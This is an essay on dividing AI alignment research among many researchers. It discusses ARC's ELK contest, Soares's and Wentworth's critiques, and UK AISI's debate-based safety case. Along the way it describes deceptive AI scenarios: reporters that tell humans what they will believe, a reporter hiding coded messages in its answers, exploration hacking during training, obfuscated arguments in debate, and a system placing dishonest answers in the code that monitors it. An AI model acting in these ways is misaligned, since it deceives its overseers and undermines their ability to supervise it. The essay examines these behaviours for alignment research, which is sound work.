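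Nobody knows which case is realistic, and Trammell says people have barely studied the question. He thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than the ceiling did. This is mildly encouraging for a small field like alignment, since it suggests there is often room to grow. But ceilings probably differ a lot between kinds of work. Engineers who share code and automatic tests can absorb a newcomer quickly, whereas a theorist still looking for the right concepts may have no work to hand over.

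Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period. This would show how progress changes with group size, and at what size extra agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes. Because every group starts from the same point, the experiment would come closer to separating λ from β than historical data can, although larger groups may still reach the harder improvements within the period.

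His example of a suitable problem is making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. People already compete to train it as fast as possible in a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that each further 1% improvement there costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. We can't tell from this estimate whether ten people working at the same time would get ten times as far as one.

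In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the paper behind the article, Trammell also suggests studying the speedrun's past improvements. If each one works without the others, different people could have found them at the same time. If an improvement helps only once an earlier one is in place, people probably had to find the two in sequence.

Both tests rely on a score that everyone accepts, which in the speedrun is the time taken to train NanoGPT. Foundational research has no comparable score for judging, for example, whether a new definition of manipulation is better than an old one. A high λ on the speedrun would therefore be weak evidence of a high λ in foundational research.

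### When repetition is worth paying for

The coverage calculation assumes that a second group on the same approach adds nothing, which would be true if the first group never missed anything. Suppose that one of the 100 approaches is right, and that a group working on it has only a 50% chance of noticing. The chance that 100 groups find the answer is then 50% if each takes a different approach and 39% if they choose at random. Choosing at random lowers the chance of success by less than before, because some of the accidental repeats put a second group on the right approach. With 200 groups, assigning two to each approach raises the chance of success to 75%.

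Repetition is even more useful for catching errors. In the earlier example of 50 research directions, only about a third of the theories that passed the available checks were right. If a second team checked those theories independently and also let through a tenth of the wrong ones, that share would rise to about 84%. Adding directions doesn't raise it. In a field where success is hard to recognise, some of the money for new directions may therefore be better spent on repeating old work.

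Overlapping work is often best done early. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, studied how many competing projects the US Air Force should run towards the same goal. The RAND Corporation had already concluded that the most efficient policy may be to run parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages of development. The case for this was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance. For example, if the chosen design costs $50 million to develop, starting with five designs at $1 million each instead of one adds only $4 million. The argument supports some overlap between rival approaches, but not paying two teams for identical work.

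Repetition has a further use in philosophy, where often no experiment can decide between answers. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely beforehand. A careful group has a 40% chance of finding the right one, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine. One group's answer is probably wrong, but if two groups working separately report the same answer, it has an 80% chance of being right, and if three do, it has a 96% chance. This is because the groups are much less likely to all make the same mistake by accident than to all find the right answer.

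In a well-known example from computer science, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proposed definitions in 1936 of what it means for a problem to be solvable by a mechanical procedure. The definitions looked very different but covered exactly the same problems. No proof can show that a formal definition matches an informal idea, so this agreement became one of the main reasons to think both definitions were right. If a funder had cancelled one project as a duplicate in 1935, mathematicians would have had less reason to trust the other definition.

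Agreement is much weaker evidence when the groups aren't independent. If the second group adopts the first group's answer half the time, the chance that an agreed answer is right falls from 80% to about 47%, hardly better than one group alone. People who had the same teachers or read the same papers may make the same mistake without copying anyone, and copies of one AI model may share even more mistakes. Agreement is also weaker evidence when some wrong answers are more appealing than others, because people who work separately can then settle on the same one.

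This conflicts with the earlier advice to share plans. Researchers avoid accidental repetition by telling one another what they are doing, but once they have seen another group's answer, their agreement with it is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Groups can partly resolve this by announcing which questions they are working on but withholding their answers until they have finished. They can then divide up most questions and deliberately give a few important ones to two groups.

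## Do separate alignment groups keep meeting the same problems?

The more often alignment groups repeat one another's work, the more effort they could save by dividing up the questions. A common claim is that groups with little contact run into the same few obstacles, and that each spends years finding them. The evidence is different for each part of this claim: that the groups work separately, that their obstacles are the same, and that finding them is slow.

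Three obstacles come up especially often. The first, which Hubinger and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* both describe, is that people can't reliably supervise a system much more capable than they are. The second is that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares describes an extreme version called the "sharp left turn", in which an AI suddenly becomes capable in many new areas but its alignment doesn't keep up. The third is that an AI's internal concepts may not match human ones, which makes it hard to find out what it knows or to direct it towards what people want.

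### Three expeditions and a cliff

Suppose three expeditions try to climb a mountain from the south, and the same cliff stops all of them. If the first had published a map, the others could have avoided the trip, so some of their effort was wasted. If every route to the summit crosses the cliff, then the cliff is a shared core of the problem, and one good ladder would help everyone. But if there is an easy path up the north side, all three plans shared the flaw of approaching from the south.

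If groups are needlessly repeating one another's work, a funder has reason to pay for shared records of what has been tried. If every approach has to solve the same core problem, the funder has reason to put more people to work on that problem. If the existing approaches share a flaw, more projects of the same kind add little, as in the earlier example of 50 research directions that might all rest on one mistaken assumption. Groups can repeat one another's work in either of the last two cases as well, so evidence of repetition doesn't settle whether the problem is avoidable.

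### 197 answers to one puzzle

The closest thing to an experiment is a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, ran in January and February 2022. It offered prizes for methods of "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the aim as getting a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer.

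In ARC's puzzle, an AI guards a diamond in a room. One part, the predictor, predicts what will happen in the room and what the security camera will show. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter by rewarding answers they can see are right.

Two kinds of reporter would score perfectly in this training: a "direct translator", which reports what is true according to the predictor, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera is misleading, for example because a thief has put up a screen showing a film of the diamond. People can't mark the answers correctly in those cases. The puzzle is to find a training method that produces the direct translator.

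Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a less exotic example. Someone asks a supposedly honest model for a superintelligent insight. The model calculates what the questioner is most likely to believe and answers that people like the questioner's opponents cause all the world's problems, which delights the questioner.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its prize contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In *ELK prize results*, the organisers write that most submissions explored approaches they had already considered, and that they "underestimated how much convergence there would be". They sorted about 90% of the submissions into families and gave a counterexample for each family, a possible case in which the method would still produce a dishonest reporter. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000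 each, totalling $274,000. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that in the first round ARC judged 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and gave $70,000 to eight of them.

| Strategy | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary more | The human simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is there or only appears to be | The reporter picks at random among stories that fit the camera picture |
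| Reject reporters that help to predict people | The human simulator must contain a model of people | A scrambled simulator hides that model |
| Reward answers that are useful to a second AI | True answers carry useful information | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
| Penalise answers that change abruptly | People's beliefs can flip when the world has hardly changed | A tiny change inside the predictor, like adding "not" to a sentence, can mean a large change in the world |
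| Penalise use of many parts of the predictor | The two reporters need different parts | Working out what a person will believe can take fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A small update should keep an honest reporter honest | The predictor adopts a new way of modelling the world, and honest translation now needs a large update |

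Many of these counterexamples share the assumption that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. If that is true, training tends to settle on the human simulator or a disguised version of it. A way to rule out the simulator would have rescued many of the proposals at once, as we would expect if they shared a core problem. But ARC was deliberately looking for the worst case, and it said that such situations may or may not come up in practice. If honest translation turns out to be easy in real systems, this problem won't arise.

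The strategy in the last row resembles Garriga-Alonso's argument for optimism. In ARC's counterexample, the strategy could fail even if each new model were only slightly more capable than the last.

The list of winners gives a rough measure of how similar the ideas were. It has 29 entries under six strategies, and 16 of them are versions of making the answers useful to a second AI. Two entries picked at random share a strategy 34% of the time, compared with 14% if the entries were spread evenly, so the six strategies had about as much variety as three equally popular ones. The winners were probably more alike than the submissions as a whole, because an entry had to survive every counterexample listed so far to win a prize.

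The contest is weaker evidence about separate groups. All the entrants had the same report, which set out the obstacle, so the results can't show that people find it independently. Entrants also read one another's work. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, an earlier prizewinner estimated that another entrant's comment had doubled his chance of having his idea, and suggested giving that person a quarter of his prize.

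Publishing the known counterexamples didn't prevent repetition either. One entrant wrote in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals* that ARC thought existing counterexamples covered two of his ideas. But these repeats took weeks rather than years, which suggests that newcomers can reach an obstacle quickly once somebody has written it down clearly.

### Five years to a useful idea

The claim that people spend years finding the obstacles rests mainly on the impressions of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who trains newcomers. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022), he guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. He said people with a background in theory tend to reinvent methods in which an AI infers what people want from their behaviour, and that he had started with one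 of those himself. He thought most newcomers took about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work.

At five years each, 100 newcomers would take 500 person-years to start doing useful work, half the total in Soares's toy task. Wentworth thought that a summer programme in which people looked for holes in their own plans had saved the typical participant about three years. The same saving for all 100 would cut the total to 200 person-years. But he had trained only about a dozen people, and he judged them by the quality of their project ideas, not by later results. He called his impressions highly subjective. Some of the five years would go on ordinary learning, which a new researcher needs even if nobody else has made the same mistakes.

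Evan Hubinger replied that the ideas Wentworth listed weren't bad, but that they were whole research topics rather than solutions. The following year, OpenAI based its plan for aligning superintelligence on one of them. People may have the same first idea because it is a good one. If so, arriving at it separately is wasteful only if they then repeat the same work on it.

Another reader, Quintin Pope, thought that alignment researchers dismiss ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. He agreed that rewarding an AI for making people smile was a terrible idea that would probably fail, but he had never seen a clear, mechanistic explanation of why it had to fail. Wentworth answered that nobody can prove that an idea fails in a field this young, so most people should ignore ideas that look unlikely to work.

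Radford Neal worried that newcomers would find it harder to notice that an experienced researcher's objection to an idea is wrong if they heard it from a mentor than if they read it in a paper. Noticing such a mistake might be the advance that the field needs. Another commenter suspected that too many people had already learned to think like a crude version of Eliezer Yudkowsky. If so, researchers may agree about the main obstacles partly because they learned from the same people. Wentworth said he gave trainees little direct feedback for this reason, and that some could predict his objections while disagreeing with them.

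### Fifteen plans and one objection

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares assessed whether other researchers' plans would help with the sharp left turn. In his view, about three approaches supported by MIRI addressed part of the problem, and one other might help if it succeeded far beyond his expectations. About two more would improve safety slightly. Nine or more either assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it, including ELK and a plan for political agreement among AI developers.

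Soares's objections to many of the nine are similar. For example, he asks how developers who want a truthful AI would keep it truthful after the turn. He tells someone who expects training to make a system more capable and better aligned at the same time that the AI may gain many of its abilities outside training, just as people learn more from culture than from their genes.

Soares's complaint is that most groups never face the main obstacle, which he summed up as "death by problem not assailed", so it doesn't show that they keep discovering the same one. If he is right, the field has a common flaw, but duplicated work on the obstacle can't become a problem until more people face it. He thought that a hundred mostly unrelated research programmes, each aimed at the problem, would give people a decent chance even if he doubted every one of them. *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment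 problem* likewise says that the plans its author has heard fail for reasons connected to a few hard parts. But its author and Soares belong to the same online community, so their verdicts are not very independent.

The survey's method also drew criticism. Soares wrote most of it as conversations with imaginary versions of other researchers, and showed only a few of the conversations to the researchers themselves. One later reviewer said they would have been embarrassed to criticise invented paraphrases instead of published words. Others defended him, saying that checking every section would have taken too long, and one praised him for engaging seriously with so much of other people's work.

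A commenter who worked at ARC gave the most detailed defence of a plan on the list. ARC's researchers wrote down specific ways an AI might gain abilities far beyond its training, such as reasoning in longer chains or learning by trial and error in a new environment. They then checked whether a proposed alignment method would still work, and added any gap to their list of problems. The commenter saw several real difficulties but none that looked fatal, and thought Soares's description of the obstacle was too vague to guide research. Soares thought ARC had avoided the central problem, while ARC thought it had divided that problem into parts people could work on.

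Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who also replied to Soares, had met a similar problem under another name. Their concern was that when an AI's picture of the world becomes more detailed, a simple stand-in for the goal can stop matching what people wanted. One of their examples was an image classifier that is supposed to detect collapsed lungs but learns to detect chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment and which are easier to see. In a separate forum discussion, someone who deploys AI in hospital radiology clinics described a related problem, saying that real scans differ so much from the training data that the team has to build more models to catch anomalies, such as images of the wrong body part.

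These people had all seen systems go wrong in new situations, though some had little to do with alignment research. Armstrong hoped that work on image classifiers would produce insights that carry over to more advanced AI. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger thought the two problems were as different as building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. Armstrong's view implies that many separate teams are working on a shared core problem, while Bensinger's implies that their problems only sound alike in summary. How often the same problems seem to recur therefore depends on how broadly people describe them.

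### Working where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth suggested why researchers might gather on easy problems. He compared the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, produces small but tangible results, and gets more funding. If this happens often, the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that ELK may require a method that doesn't rely on accurate sensors at all. She can't see where to start, so she turns to something easier and finds a reason to justify it.

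This would explain how an obstacle could stop many people without leaving much trace. If ten people a year each spend three months on ELK and leave without writing anything down, they use two and a half person-years, and the next person still has to start from the beginning. That wasted repetition wouldn't appear in a list of published papers.

But Alice, Bob and Carol are invented, and Wentworth gives no count of real cases. He took it as given that most of the field works on easy problems, admitted that most of the researchers he was criticising would disagree, and sent them elsewhere to argue about it. Leike's "easy mode" remark is only a partial concession, because it was about today's models, not about researchers avoiding hard problems. The ARC commenter would start with the hardest difficulties that people can describe concretely, hoping that solving them teaches general lessons. Under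 Wentworth's earlier essay, another reader worried that researchers abandon ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, even though perhaps no idea is guaranteed to. Wentworth replied that a plan has to withstand surprises, since a new field is sure to produce some.

Wentworth and Soares, two of the best-known advocates of working on the core of alignment, also disagree about where the central problem is. Wentworth uses ELK as his example of a hard problem that people avoid, while Soares lists it among the plans that avoid the hard problem. A newcomer would therefore get different advice from each about what to work on.

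Wentworth proposes recruiting people with about the technical skill of a physics PhD and letting them form a community mostly separate from the current field. They would duplicate some work, but their conclusions would be more independent. If they met the same obstacles as everyone else, that would be better evidence of a shared core than any the existing field can supply.

### How far apart the groups are

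In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured isolation across a larger division, between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the selected papers matched both safety and ethics keywords. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure would be about 50% if people chose partners at random from two equally large fields.

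This probably overstates the separation, since the study labels authors by their papers, and writing a paper together makes two people's labels more alike. Someone who has published only on safety therefore can't have a co-author in the data who has published only on ethics, because their joint paper would count for both. About half the authors had a mixed record.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which they take to mean that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of it comes from the shape of the whole network, not from the divide. The number of steps between people is better evidence of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

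Separate fields can still meet the same problems. Roytburg and Miller suggest that transparency in AI ethics and interpretability in AI safety both deal with models whose inner workings people can't see. They also pair accountability with scalable oversight, since both concern human supervision. However, much accountability research is about which person or institution is responsible when an AI causes harm, and a better way to check a superhuman model's work wouldn't settle that. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the two fields share core problems.

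The study can't show how isolated alignment groups are from one another, because it treats safety as a single field. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where alignment researchers publish much of their work. And co-authorship data don't include connections between people who read one another's papers without working together.

Academia's contribution to alignment is similarly hard to measure. One forum writer estimated from headcounts that academics already do a large share of the relevant work, even after heavily discounting for how little academic research bears on alignment. A critic thought the small community of dedicated safety researchers had done about 70% of the work by value, and gave the writer about a 30% chance of being roughly right. The writer later decided that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound, and asked for any measure of productivity that could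 replace headcounts. If the writer is right, dedicated researchers probably repeat some academic work without knowing it.

One reader complained that alignment researchers could have understood agency and prediction several years sooner by building on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work. In the reader's view, they prefer to invent their own versions because it is more fun and earns more votes on forums, whereas academic researchers have to build on earlier results to get published. Wentworth also describes theorists who reinvent known methods. These are plausible cases of needless repetition, but nobody has counted them or shown how much time they waste.

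Secrecy makes repetition harder to avoid. Another forum critic complained that outsiders often couldn't tell what MIRI had tried. Yudkowsky had described as failures some papers on corrigibility, the design of AI that accepts correction, but the critic knew of no detailed account of why MIRI's approaches had failed. Without one, other groups can't check MIRI's conclusions or avoid its mistakes.

### Counting obstacles

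A proper study of duplication would need dated records of what each group tried, what stopped it and how many person-years it had spent by then, including for abandoned and unpublished work. Judges could then decide which obstacles were the same, without knowing which group had reported them. Their level of disagreement would show how much the result depends on wording. The study would also need records of what each group had read, because two groups that learned of an obstacle from the same essay didn't discover it independently.

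Researchers would have to compare approaches with different assumptions to tell whether a recurring obstacle is part of the alignment problem or comes from a flaw the approaches share. If it stops every method that trains a model on human judgements but no others, researchers may be able to avoid it by using a different kind of method. If it also stops methods that don't use human judgements, it is more likely to be part of the problem.

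Overlap between groups could help estimate how many obstacles are still undiscovered. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see how many turn up in the next. Suppose one group finds 12 obstacles and another finds 10, of which six are also on the first list. The first group has found 60% of the second group's obstacles, so if the groups worked independently, it has probably found about 60% of all obstacles. If 12 is about 60% of the total, there are about 20 obstacles. The two lists contain 16 different ones, so about four remain undiscovered.

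The estimate will be too low if both groups learned to look in the same places. If eight obstacles were on both lists, the same calculation would give 15 in total, of which the groups have found 14. They might conclude that they were nearly finished when many more obstacles remained that neither had learned to notice.

A funder could run a cheaper test by repeating ARC's contest with a new puzzle. Half of the entrants, chosen at random, would also receive a list of known counterexamples. Comparing how long each half took to produce an idea new to the organisers would show how much time the list saves, and comparing the variety of their proposals would show whether it also discourages people from trying something different.

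## Splitting alignment into problems that many people can work on

A list of known obstacles saves effort only if somebody uses it to divide up the work. The most developed attempt comes from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches ways to make them safer. In the method it set out in 2025, the team first sketches a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nobody can complete such an argument for very capable AI yet, so the sketch has gaps. The team then tries to restate each gap as a problem in an existing field, such as complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need, and funds specialists in that field to work on it.

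The method is attractive because specialists don't have to learn the whole of alignment first. The team thought most of its questions didn't depend on progress on the others, and that there were enough to occupy ten times as many alignment theorists. If so, the method would raise the limit Trammell describes on how many researchers a field can use at once.

### From a safety case to a theorem

The team's worked example is debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge who couldn't check the answer alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in 2018. The hope is that training on this game rewards honesty, because the opponent can expose a lie.

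Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving built the argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The top claim is that an AI company can let a system do research inside the company without the system sabotaging it, for example by reporting false results. Four other claims support it:

1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
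3. The system stays about as honest once the company is using it.
4. The company can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

The second claim had a known flaw, and Irving told 80,000 Hours how it was found. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She kept finding flaws in the rules and fixing them until she got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater could only say that there was probably an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater would reply that a real error ought to be easy to point out. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

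In complexity theory terms, the problem is to find rules under which an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave a partial answer in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, so it doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to show that some of these probabilities are too high or too low. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the result as showing that honest debaters can win with resources comparable to their opponents' if the problem is stable.

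Stability means, roughly, that small errors about the smaller claims don't change the verdict on the main one. Suppose the majority of 1,000 pieces of evidence decides a question, and 700 of them favour one answer. If the estimator's probability for each piece is off by 0.1 percentage points, the expected count changes by at most one, so the verdict stays the same. A proof with 1,000 steps is different, because one wrong step invalidates it. If the estimator gives each step an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 37% chance, but adding 0.1 points to each step would make the proof certain. The theorem gives no guarantee for such a proof unless somebody finds another way to break it up.

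In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presented simpler rules with a stronger guarantee, under which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. But the new rules cover exactly the same stable problems as the old ones, so they still don't cover long and fragile arguments. Irving said in his interview that "we don't have a good solution to this problem", and he expects any method of supervising superhuman AI could run into it.

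The first claim is further from being proved. A system might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies during training, which is called exploration hacking. Training would then never reward those strategies and never reach the honest outcome the theory describes. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, suggested two ways to study this. Mathematicians could make small changes to a trained network's internal settings and look for signs that it had been holding back. Interpretability researchers could search for inputs that make an apparently well-behaved system misbehave. Pfau said that training methods with good evidence against exploration hacking were still a long way off.

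The fourth claim raises a problem about rare errors. Theorems of this kind usually guarantee honesty in all but a small fraction of cases. If a system answers one question in 1,000 dishonestly and the company asks it 50,000 questions a year, it will give about 50 dishonest answers a year. Fifty random errors might do little harm, but a system that could choose where to make them might put them all in the code that monitors it. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of problems for specialists in that field, asks whether anyone can restrict what a system does in the cases where honesty isn't guaranteed.

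The drawback of dividing the work like this is that a safety case needs all of its claims to be true, whereas one success may be enough among rival research directions. If each of the four claims has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 41%. Making one of them certain raises that only to 51%.

### Who took up the problems

AISI launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund this work and other alignment research. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was about £450,000. Grantees can also get computing credits and an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. The backers include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according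 to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The project's future is less certain than it looked when the awards were announced in February 2026. A second round was due that summer, but applications are closed and AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

The research areas follow academic disciplines, so specialists can go straight to their own. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity among them. Within learning theory, AISI separates established problems from questions with no earlier work that it knows of. One such question is how fast a model can learn from debates while still being guaranteed to settle on honesty.

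*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Irving said that about 100 were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. About 60 received grants, so the number of good projects was probably limited more by funding than by a shortage of good applicants. These totals don't show how many applicants were new to alignment, or how many will stay in the field when their grants end.

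It is too early to judge most of the funded work, but specialists are using the debate results. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how little of a debate a human judge needs to inspect. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) draws on the safety case, prover-estimator debate, and research on mathematical proof systems that goes back to the 1980s. These papers are evidence that people can work on the problem with the tools of an established field, but not that the Alignment Project recruited anyone, because people could have taken up published problems without it.

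Some of the answers fit together. The October debate protocol could replace the 2025 one in the argument for the second claim without any change to the other three. But all four claims are about honesty, and a company could establish them and still have a system that leaks secrets. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that a system can debate honestly and still disclose information it shouldn't. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves limits on how well a system can convince an overseer while hiding the secret information behind its answer, and extends these limits to debate.

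### A proof by a hundred people

Mathematicians divided up a very large task when they classified the finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 people wrote the proof, which takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages in about 500 papers, most of them published between 1955 and 2004. If each author spent five to ten years on it, which is only a guess, the total was 500 to 1,000 person-years.

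Hardly any of this work could have been divided among mathematicians in 1950. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed a way to identify a simple group from a small part of it, using an element that, like a reflection, has no net effect when applied twice. The method would work only if the group contained such an element. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in a 255-page paper, that every finite simple group does, apart from those in the simplest family. Others developed techniques for particular cases, and in 1972 Daniel Gorenstein presented a 16-step programme for finishing the proof.

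Many mathematicians then worked on different steps at the same time, and by the early 1980s Gorenstein had announced that the proof was complete. The programme had come 18 years after Brauer's proposal, and the announcement came only about ten years after the programme. The work in those 18 years wasn't strictly sequential, but the later work depended on ideas from a few people.

The announcement was premature because the proof for one difficult class, the quasithin groups, was incomplete. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on that class but never finished or published the manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004, about twenty years after the announcement, with more than 1,200 pages. When a hundred people each understand a part of a proof, somebody still has to check that the parts add up to a complete one.

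A safety case can help with the checking because it states what each part is for. But nobody can prove that a list of claims covers every way an AI system might do harm, whereas group theorists could prove that every simple group fell under one of their cases. The debate argument, for example, did not cover leaking secrets.

### Where Polymath got stuck

The Polymath projects tried to divide mathematical work among many people with much less planning. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem by commenting on his blog. Roughly, the theorem is that in a noughts-and-crosses grid with enough dimensions, any reasonably large set of squares contains a complete line. Gowers and Michael Nielsen later counted 27 contributors, who wrote about 800 substantive comments in 37 days. By then they had the main ideas of a proof, and the published paper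 was 45 pages long. The participants had the advantage of knowing that the theorem was true, because other mathematicians had proved it in 1991 by a different method.

Later projects had mixed results.

| Project | Problem | What the group achieved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath5, from 2010 | Erdős discrepancy problem | Reduced it to a narrower problem, then stalled | Terence Tao solved it in 2015, using the reduction |
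| Polymath8, 2013–14 | Gaps between primes | Cut a bound from 70 million to 4,680, and later from 600 to 246 | In between, James Maynard's new method had reached 600 |
| Polymath10, from 2015 | Sunflower conjecture | No proof | Four people made a large advance in 2019 |
| Polymath11, from 2016 | Union-closed sets conjecture | No proof | Justin Gilmer, working alone, made a large advance in 2022 |

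Polymath8 shows how quickly a group can work once one person has found the framework. Yitang Zhang, working alone, had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. His argument went through several intermediate quantities, so people with different skills could improve each one separately, and everyone could see the bound fall. But Maynard, like Zhang, found his method independently of the group.

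The groups that stalled also had exactly stated problems and some very able members. They seem to have lacked an idea that would break the problem into manageable parts. A few projects can't establish a general rule, and the table leaves out several smaller successes, but these cases suggest that a problem can be well defined and still be hard to share. Tao used Polymath5's reduction five years later, so a stalled project can still be useful.

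### Helping people who have to think alone

If some alignment theory needs a Brauer or a Zhang, a funder can still try to speed that person up. One proposal is to pay for help with everything that gets in the way of their research, including cooking, errands and literature searches. The researcher in the earlier example spent thirty of her fifty hours a week thinking. If helpers took over the other twenty hours of work and she could think well for all fifty, a 25-year chain of insights would take 15 years. If helpers doubled her speed, as Soares thinks they might, it would take 12.5. Neither would be fast enough if superintelligence arrives in two to three years, which Irving considers the most likely date.

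Tutors could speed up the learning that a chain requires. A theorist who needs an unfamiliar branch of mathematics might get an answer from an expert in an hour instead of reading for a week. This works best when she already knows what to ask. The Alignment Project does the reverse, giving specialists from other fields someone to ask about alignment.

Another suggestion is to form small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a good manager, and to fund a hundred or even a thousand of them, expecting about 1% to succeed. If a hundred teams each have an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. This would take 400 people, and it would increase the number of attempts without shortening the chain of reasoning in any of them.

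Finding people who think well together may be harder than paying them. A researcher with experience in academia guessed that, even among competent people interested in the same topic, only one pair in 200 to 1,000 would have similar enough ideas and get on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form only 45 pairs, which probably include no such match, while a hundred form 4,950, which might include 5 to 25. If the guess is roughly right, a larger field could help even with theoretical work that can't be divided among many people, provided that the right people meet.

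### Who chooses the parts

The history of the classification also supports the main objection to AISI's method. Gorenstein could divide the problem into sensible parts in 1972 because others had spent years building the theory. If alignment still lacks its framework, a list of gaps drawn up now may contain the wrong problems. The list would also tend to favour problems that are easy to state, which is the mistake Wentworth compares to a drunk searching under a streetlight.

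The team's own account partly supports this. It started with honesty partly because honesty is "relatively easy to be precise about", but also because it thought that honesty was probably necessary for safe superintelligence and that honest systems could help with the rest of alignment. The team admitted that many of its listed problems weren't concrete enough to work on yet. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* adds that some areas have more detail mostly because the team and its collaborators had worked on them, not because they matter more.

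But the method was partly a response to the same worry. The team thought that researchers drift towards attractive or manageable problems because they can't see which ones matter to the whole, and a safety case gives them a way to examine this. Drawing up the case also led Irving to think that exploration hacking might be a larger part of the problem than he had realised, and nobody had made it easy to state. The obfuscated arguments problem, which came from an experiment that went wrong, is also hard, so the list isn't limited to easy puzzles.

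The parts may also remain useful if the framework used to choose them is dropped. Pfau expected many of the same problems to arise if debate were replaced with another way of supervising AI. One reader of the team's plan didn't expect debate to work, but thought that some of the problems would be useful anyway. Groups that favour different methods could test this by drawing up safety cases separately and then comparing the gaps. If most gaps appeared in only one group's safety case, the choice of parts would depend heavily on the method.

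Some of the team's leaders have since moved towards dividing the work less. In 2026 Irving, Pfau and others left to start Resolution, a nonprofit that combines members of the AISI team with Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* it had nearly 30 by August. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Together these are several times what the Alignment Project awarded to 60 separate teams.

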